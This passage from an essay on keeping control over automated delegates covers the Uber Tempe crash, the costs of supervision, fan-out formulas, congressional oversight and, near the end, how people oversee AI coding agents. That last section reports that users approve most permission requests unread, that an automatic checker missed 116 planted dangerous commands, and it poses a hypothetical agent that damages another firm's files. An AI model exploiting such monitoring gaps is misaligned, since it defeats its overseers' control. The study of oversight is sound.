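| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard | Looking down |
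| About 1 second | Still leaves the emergency to the operator | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car approached at 45 miles an hour and hit her at 39. It had slowed only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Uber's system had no emergency braking for crashes it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator in such cases. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

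The operator would have had more time to react by watching the road than by waiting for the system to recognise the danger. When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was a little over 100 metres from the point of impact. A driver who reacts in a second and a half and then brakes hard can stop from 45 miles an hour in about 60 metres. She might have seen a pedestrian at night later than the car's sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If she had waited for the system, she would have had 1.2 seconds and about 20 metres, which is less time than most drivers need to move a foot to the brake.

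Nothing suggests that the operator had lost the skill to step in. The board ruled out her licence, her experience, her knowledge of the system, tiredness and drugs as factors. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It named Uber's poor oversight of its operators as one of the contributing causes.

For most of those six seconds, the car would have stopped if she had tried to stop it. In that sense she had control and neglected to use it, which is how the New Jersey judges saw Packin and his cruise control. But once she looked down, she had no way of learning that she needed to stop, so she no longer had control in any sense that could have helped the pedestrian. Only someone or something else could have prompted her to look up again.

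Tempe is an extreme case because she chose to watch the show, but the board described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a screen effectively for more than half an hour when little happened on it.

### Missing when called on

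Unlike the shopkeeper, whose finkish memory of the alarm code disappears just when she needs it, a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate by beacon lost the ability years before he needed it. Nothing in those years revealed the loss, so he and his airline would have gone on believing he could still do it until the computer failed.

The siren made the shopkeeper forget, but the pedestrian had no such effect on the operator in Tempe. She could have taken over at almost any moment she chose, though she didn't get to choose when she would be needed. People mostly take over from machines in situations the machines can't handle, which are often hard for people too, and they do so after a long stretch in which nothing required their attention. Suppose a supervisor would succeed in 98 of 100 takeovers at random moments, but only in 60 of 100 in thick fog or with a broken sensor. If her machine works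 perfectly except in those conditions, the second figure measures her control, but a drill on a clear day would measure the first.

This also weakens the comparison between machines and habits that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio relied on. A tennis player who has handed her grip over to habit still uses the skill in every match, and the habit improves with use. A person who hands navigation to a computer stops navigating, so they no longer get any practice.

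### Practice, rotation and warnings

Defenders of delegation can reply that nobody has to let an ability lapse. A person can practise, share the monitoring with someone else, arrange earlier warnings or choose a machine that never needs anyone to step in. Bainbridge proposed several of these remedies herself. Strauch's reassessment of her *Ironies of Automation* is subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years", and the evidence that the remedies work is patchy.

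Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if the idea sounded laughable, giving them a simulator. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be there at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Judging by the pilots in Casner's simulator, occasional practice may be enough to maintain the physical side of a skill that was learned well in the first place. Practice at handling the unexpected is harder to arrange. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised making sense of puzzling instruments did no better on any of the three instrument failures than pilots who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures over and over. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general ways to solve problems. Casner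 and colleagues are more hopeful about practising navigation, and cite good evidence that fairly simple computer simulators might maintain such skills.

The doctors in the Polish trial worked with the software on some days and without it on others, so the trial was also an unintended test of rotation. If the software caused the fall in their detection rate, rotation was not enough by itself to prevent it, though doctors who never worked unassisted might have declined further.

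People also have to do the practice, and they may not want to. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment, about 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and record people's screens. An employer who tells her staff to practise without AI on Fridays should probably expect some of them to use it anyway.

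Another possibility is to add a second person. Uber originally put two operators in each test car but later removed one. The NTSB thought this removed a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining operator. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. Before the crash, it could check the recordings but rarely did. The board wrote that these changes began to address the problem, but it had no figures to show whether they made a crash less likely, and a second operator can get bored as easily as the first.

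Warnings have the strongest quantitative evidence, since an alert cuts the average takeover time by almost two-thirds. But quick takeovers go with harsher driving, which suggests that drivers need more time as well as a louder warning. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) works on predicting how long a takeover will take, so that each driver gets enough time for the situation. That would help the 5% of drivers for whom a fixed ten-second warning is not enough.

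But a machine can give early warning only of trouble it detects early. A car can announce a motorway exit a kilometre ahead because it has a map. Uber's system tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it determined that a collision was imminent, and a longer warning setting would not have made it do so sooner. For a similar reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", since an automatic controller in a plant may compensate so well for a developing fault that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

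### Machines that need no rescue

If people can't reliably take over in time, designers can stop asking them to. Bainbridge based the choice on how quickly a failure develops and how easily the process can be stopped. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where the operator has several minutes, she can work out what is happening and act. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the process should not be built.

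The crash in Tempe was one of the failures that unfold in seconds, at least from the moment the system identified the danger. The NTSB found that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it, and that restoring it after the crash reduced the risk. This finding is a sensible engineering judgement rather than a measurement. It is also consistent with the Delft philosophers' argument for a car that pulls over when its driver stops paying attention.

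A defender of delegation can welcome such designs, but they change her position. The cars are designed on the assumption that the person inside can't step in, so her control can no longer depend on being able to. Any control she has comes from earlier and slower decisions, such as which car to buy, where to let it drive and whether to keep using it. A defender who follows Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio will say that this is overall control, and that nobody needs more. Losing a few seconds' awareness of the road does no harm to decisions that can wait a month.

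The slow loss of skill does matter for those decisions, and designs that don't need a person to step in may speed it up. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people. Di Nucci's department could vote to remove its automatic lights because everyone in it can still work a switch. A hospital can also vote to drop its detection software, but if its doctors have had the software since their first day of training, somebody will have to teach them to look for adenomas without it, and the people who could have done so may have retired.

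## What delegation saves once supervision is paid for

If a hospital wants its doctors to stay good at finding adenomas without the software, it has to schedule sessions in which they work unaided, and in those sessions it gets no benefit from the software it bought. Practice is one cost of keeping control of a delegate. The delegator also has to explain the task, check how it is going and put mistakes right. People who delegate for economic reasons want to save time, attention or money, and they succeed only if all this costs less than the task itself:

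*Delegation saves if doing the task costs more than setting up the delegate, supervising it and repairing its mistakes.*

More supervision usually means fewer repairs, but past some point the extra supervision takes more work than the repairs it prevents. An invented example shows how closer supervision can turn the saving from delegation into a loss.

The owner of a small shop spends 300 minutes a week answering 100 customer emails, at three minutes each. She hands the job to a program. Updating its instructions takes her 30 minutes a week, and ten of its 100 replies contain a mistake. If she catches a bad reply before it goes out, she writes a new one in three minutes. If she misses it, she spends 15 minutes sorting out the problem with the customer. If she skims the replies, she spends one minute on each and catches six of the ten mistakes. If she checks each reply against the customer's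 order, she spends two and a half minutes on each and catches nine.

| Supervision | Setting up | Reading | Rewriting | Repairing | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 180 | 120 |
| Skimming | 30 | 100 | 18 | 60 | 208 | 92 |
| Careful checking | 30 | 250 | 27 | 15 | 322 | −22 |

She saves the most time by not reading the replies. Checking them carefully takes 22 minutes longer than writing every email herself, because judging a reply properly takes nearly as long as writing one.

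The result depends on how long a missed mistake takes to repair. If each one takes an hour, the total is 630 minutes with no supervision, 388 with skimming and 367 with careful checking. Careful checking is now the best way to supervise the program, but she would spend less time answering the emails herself.

She might still save time by choosing which emails to hand over. Suppose that only mistakes about refunds take an hour to repair, that 20 of the 100 emails are about refunds, and that the program is wrong equally often on every kind of email. If she lets the program answer every email and reads none of its replies, she spends 270 minutes. If she answers the refund emails herself and leaves the rest to the program, she spends 210.

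Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study this kind of sorting in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. They use "delegate" only for a machine that acts without anyone reviewing its choice. In their model, a person groups the cases that look the same to her and hands over each group in which the machine would do better on average than she would. She can sort only by what she can see, so a driver may hand an ordinary-looking road to her car because she doesn't know about a hidden driveway that tends to cause accidents. Similarly, the shop owner can't keep back an email if she can't tell from it that it will turn into a refund request.

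### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for the cost of supervision. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define this as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she then has to spend on it to bring it back to its best. If the robots are all alike and work independently, the largest number she can manage is:

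*(neglect time / interaction time) + 1*

If each robot has a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, one operator can handle six robots. While one robot runs on its own for ten minutes, she can attend to the five others for two minutes each before returning to the first.

Neglect time depends on the robot, its surroundings and the supervisor's standards. A robot that can cross an empty warehouse alone may need help every few minutes in a crowded one. A supervisor who insists on better performance has to return sooner, so each robot takes up more of her time. If she cuts the neglect time from ten minutes to four, she can manage only three robots.

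The formula also assumes that the robots need her one at a time and that she never rests. Six robots at two minutes each fill the whole twelve-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard she should take on four robots, which would keep her busy for two-thirds of each cycle.

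Cummings and Mitchell's main addition is the time that machines spend waiting for their supervisor. If two need help at once, one has to wait its turn. A machine may also wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her, either because she is overloaded or because she is bored. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

*(neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1*

If each robot in the example waits three minutes on average, she can manage three of them instead of six.

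A simulator study tested the idea by having one person supervise four drones on a mission against air defences. Allowing for waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, and the main cause of waiting was that operators had lost track of what was happening. The prediction still fell by 36 per cent under "management by exception", in which the automation goes ahead unless the operator objects. This should remove most of the queuing, but it still relies on the operator noticing when to object.

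A supervisor can also misjudge how long she can safely leave a machine. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. If she trusts the ten-minute robot for only five minutes, she keeps interrupting work that was going well. If she trusts it for twenty, she may take on eleven robots and leave each one in trouble for half the time she is away. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

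In the simulations described in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, however, the largest workable team was always at least as large as the formula's estimate. Interaction and neglect times varied in those simulations, and a good schedule can take advantage of the variation, for instance by dealing with the quickest problems first. This suggests that software can shorten the queue by showing the supervisor which robot to help next. Such software doesn't help much when neither it nor the supervisor has detected that a robot is in trouble.

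### Watching for rare faults

Supervising is harder than it sounds because most of what a supervisor looks at is fine. Bainbridge's warning that people can't watch an uneventful screen effectively for more than about half an hour goes back to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

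*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, disputes the older explanation that people detect less over time because watching demands too little and bores them. People who had done vigilance tasks rated them as demanding and reported more stress afterwards, and blood flow to the brain declined as their detection rate did. If Warm and his colleagues are right, time spent watching counts as work even when the watcher never intervenes.

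People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching artificial luggage scans for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

The better a delegate is, the fewer faults a supervisor catches per hour of checking. Suppose she spends a minute on each item and catches 70 per cent of the faults. She catches one about every two hours and 20 minutes if one item in 100 is faulty, but only about every 238 hours if one in 10,000 is, assuming she stays equally alert. Checking everything could still be worth it if a single fault might kill someone, but few people could do it well.

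### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures have a similar problem, since nobody in Congress could read every decision of every federal agency. Political scientists used to complain that Congress neglected its duty to supervise the agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that Congress had mostly chosen a way of supervising them that took less effort.

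"Congressional Oversight Overlooked" calls the expensive method a "police patrol". Legislators or their staff examine a sample of an agency's decisions on their own initiative, looking for something wrong. With a "fire alarm", legislators set up rules that help other people look for problems. For example, an agency may have to announce its plans, and anyone affected can then complain to Congress or go to court. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that nobody minds, and they miss most of the bad ones because they examine only a sample. Fire alarms cost Congress less because the people affected pay for much of the search, and those people usually know where the trouble is.

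When the shop owner leaves the program's replies unread, she is relying on a fire alarm that her customers ring. This works well for some mistakes, such as a promised delivery that never comes, because the customer will write again. But a customer who receives the same refund twice may well keep quiet, and the owner's table of costs leaves out such losses because she never hears about them. People also don't complain about harm they haven't noticed, or harm too small to be worth an email. A short patrol, such as spending five minutes a month comparing refunds with returned goods, can cover some of these gaps.

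A fire alarm also goes off only after harm has begun, which is soon enough for office lights but not for drones. A delegator who relies on alarms therefore keeps control only over harm that is slow enough to stop or easy enough to repair.

### When the supervisor never steps in

If alarms work and the delegate behaves well, the delegator does nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether they are in control, have lost control or have stopped caring. Similarly, a driver who is coasting looks the same from the pavement as one who is asleep, until something such as a dog in the road requires them to brake.

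Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, raised this difficulty in 1982 about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. Critics believed that such agencies did as they pleased, because Congress rarely held hearings on them and approved their budgets with little scrutiny. Weingast and Moran replied that a Congress in full control would behave the same way, because hearings are expensive and it can keep them for agencies that get out of hand. The better the threat of hearings works, the less often Congress needs to hold them. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, student notes on their longer 1983 article, attributes this to anticipated reactions, meaning that officials adjust to what Congress would do before it acts. The staffing agency that supplied workers to Browning-Ferris had a similar reason not to send anyone its client might reject.

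A supervisor's silence is weak evidence of whether she is paying attention. Suppose an attentive supervisor would have to step in about one week in 50, and an inattentive one never would. A quiet week has a 98 per cent chance under the attentive supervisor and a 100 per cent chance under the inattentive one, so an observer learns almost nothing from it. A quiet year has only about a 35 per cent chance under the attentive supervisor, so it is some evidence of inattention. But if the delegate is so good that even an attentive supervisor would never need to step in, a quiet decade doesn't help to distinguish the two.

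Weingast and Moran reasoned that if Congress controlled the FTC, the agency's work should change when its overseers' wishes changed. They measured those wishes by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave members of the Senate subcommittee overseeing the agency. In the years between 1964 and 1976 when the subcommittee's scores were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under an old law protecting small businesses.

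After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before, and the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The FTC continued its existing investigations, and over the next two years Congress stopped the most controversial ones and restricted the agency's powers. Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC had been doing what the previous subcommittee wanted and that the new one was reversing course, though many people took the episode as proof that the agency had been out of control. On their reading, Congress had real power over the agency even before using it, though that power took a couple of years to have its full effect.

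This is much better evidence than a count of hearings, but it isn't conclusive. The same public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have influenced the senators and the FTC separately. In 1987, the political scientist Terry Moe criticized both the FTC studies and the theory behind them. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, from the same collection of student notes, he objected that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that it is possible. He also pointed out that politicians have little reason to correct an agency that has drifted from their wishes unless it would win them votes. In Frankfurt's terms, Congress might then be in a position to intervene but not be prepared to.

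The disagreement continued after both articles. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one group of scholars who thought delegating to experts amounted to abdicating, because the experts would mislead legislators, and another who assumed oversight was enough to prevent this. Both groups could cite quiet years as evidence for their view.

Control over a machine is easier to test. The owner of a thermostat can turn the dial and see whether the room gets warmer, which is Weingast and Moran's test without the rival explanations. That shows whether the thermostat responds to her, but not whether she would notice if it went wrong. To find that out, someone has to create a fault on purpose and see whether she catches it.

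### People who supervise AI agents

Software agents that act on a person's behalf raise all these problems at once. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs code on its user's computer. By default, it used to need the user's approval before each action, which amounts to a police patrol that stops every car. Users can also let it run without asking and interrupt it when they want to.

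Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, which rose to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

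Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt the agent, but someone who lets it run has to step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic says effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which is very close to Frankfurt's second condition for guidance.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable view, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, about 91 turns in 100 pass without an interruption, and we can't tell from the figures how many of those needed one. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These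 users were plainly paying some attention, but mostly to whether the work was getting done.

The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The user learns of the agent's doubts with almost no effort, but gets no warning when the agent is confidently wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

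Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could mean that nearly every request is safe or that people click without reading. To find out which, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

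An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent), including 800 that the human testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the checker had let through. Using both together would therefore have raised the share caught to 89.6 per cent, but a person would still have had to read every request.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the checker the default for many of its customers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they need. But they would have to be much more careful to close a gap of 75 percentage points. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, someone who approves each request without reading it has formal authority over the agent but hardly any real authority.

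People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3 per cent of its requests about single actions. Some of the plans are surely rejected as a matter of taste, but users who reject plans this often are probably reading them.

The user also delegates the checking, and the checker missed 116 of the planted commands. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. This safeguard brings her back when the checker blocks many actions, but not when it misses something. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

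That advice agrees with a broader proposal by three Google DeepMind researchers in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) that supervision should vary with the task and be stricter when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Sending an email, for example, is irreversible in a way that drafting one isn't. How easily someone can check the result also matters. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, so its author hardly needs to be trustworthy, but open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or expensive checking. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events.

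Tomašev and colleagues accept that for high-stakes work, rigorous monitoring may make AI more expensive than a human delegate. The shop owner was in much the same position when each missed mistake took an hour to repair. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question requests that break no explicit rule but don't fit the situation. These are proposals, and the paper leaves open how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

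Anthropic's figures suggest roughly how much attention such a policy could save. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. A person who had to approve only those would see about eight requests in every thousand actions, few enough that she might read them. The estimate depends on Claude's classification of the actions, and on the agent recognising an irreversible step before taking it.

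Even a loud alarm has limited use if the owner doesn't realise it's about her agent. Suppose an agent damages another firm's files. The victim may raise the alarm the same day without knowing whose agent did it. The owner could switch her agent off at any time, but she has no reason to until she connects it to the damage.
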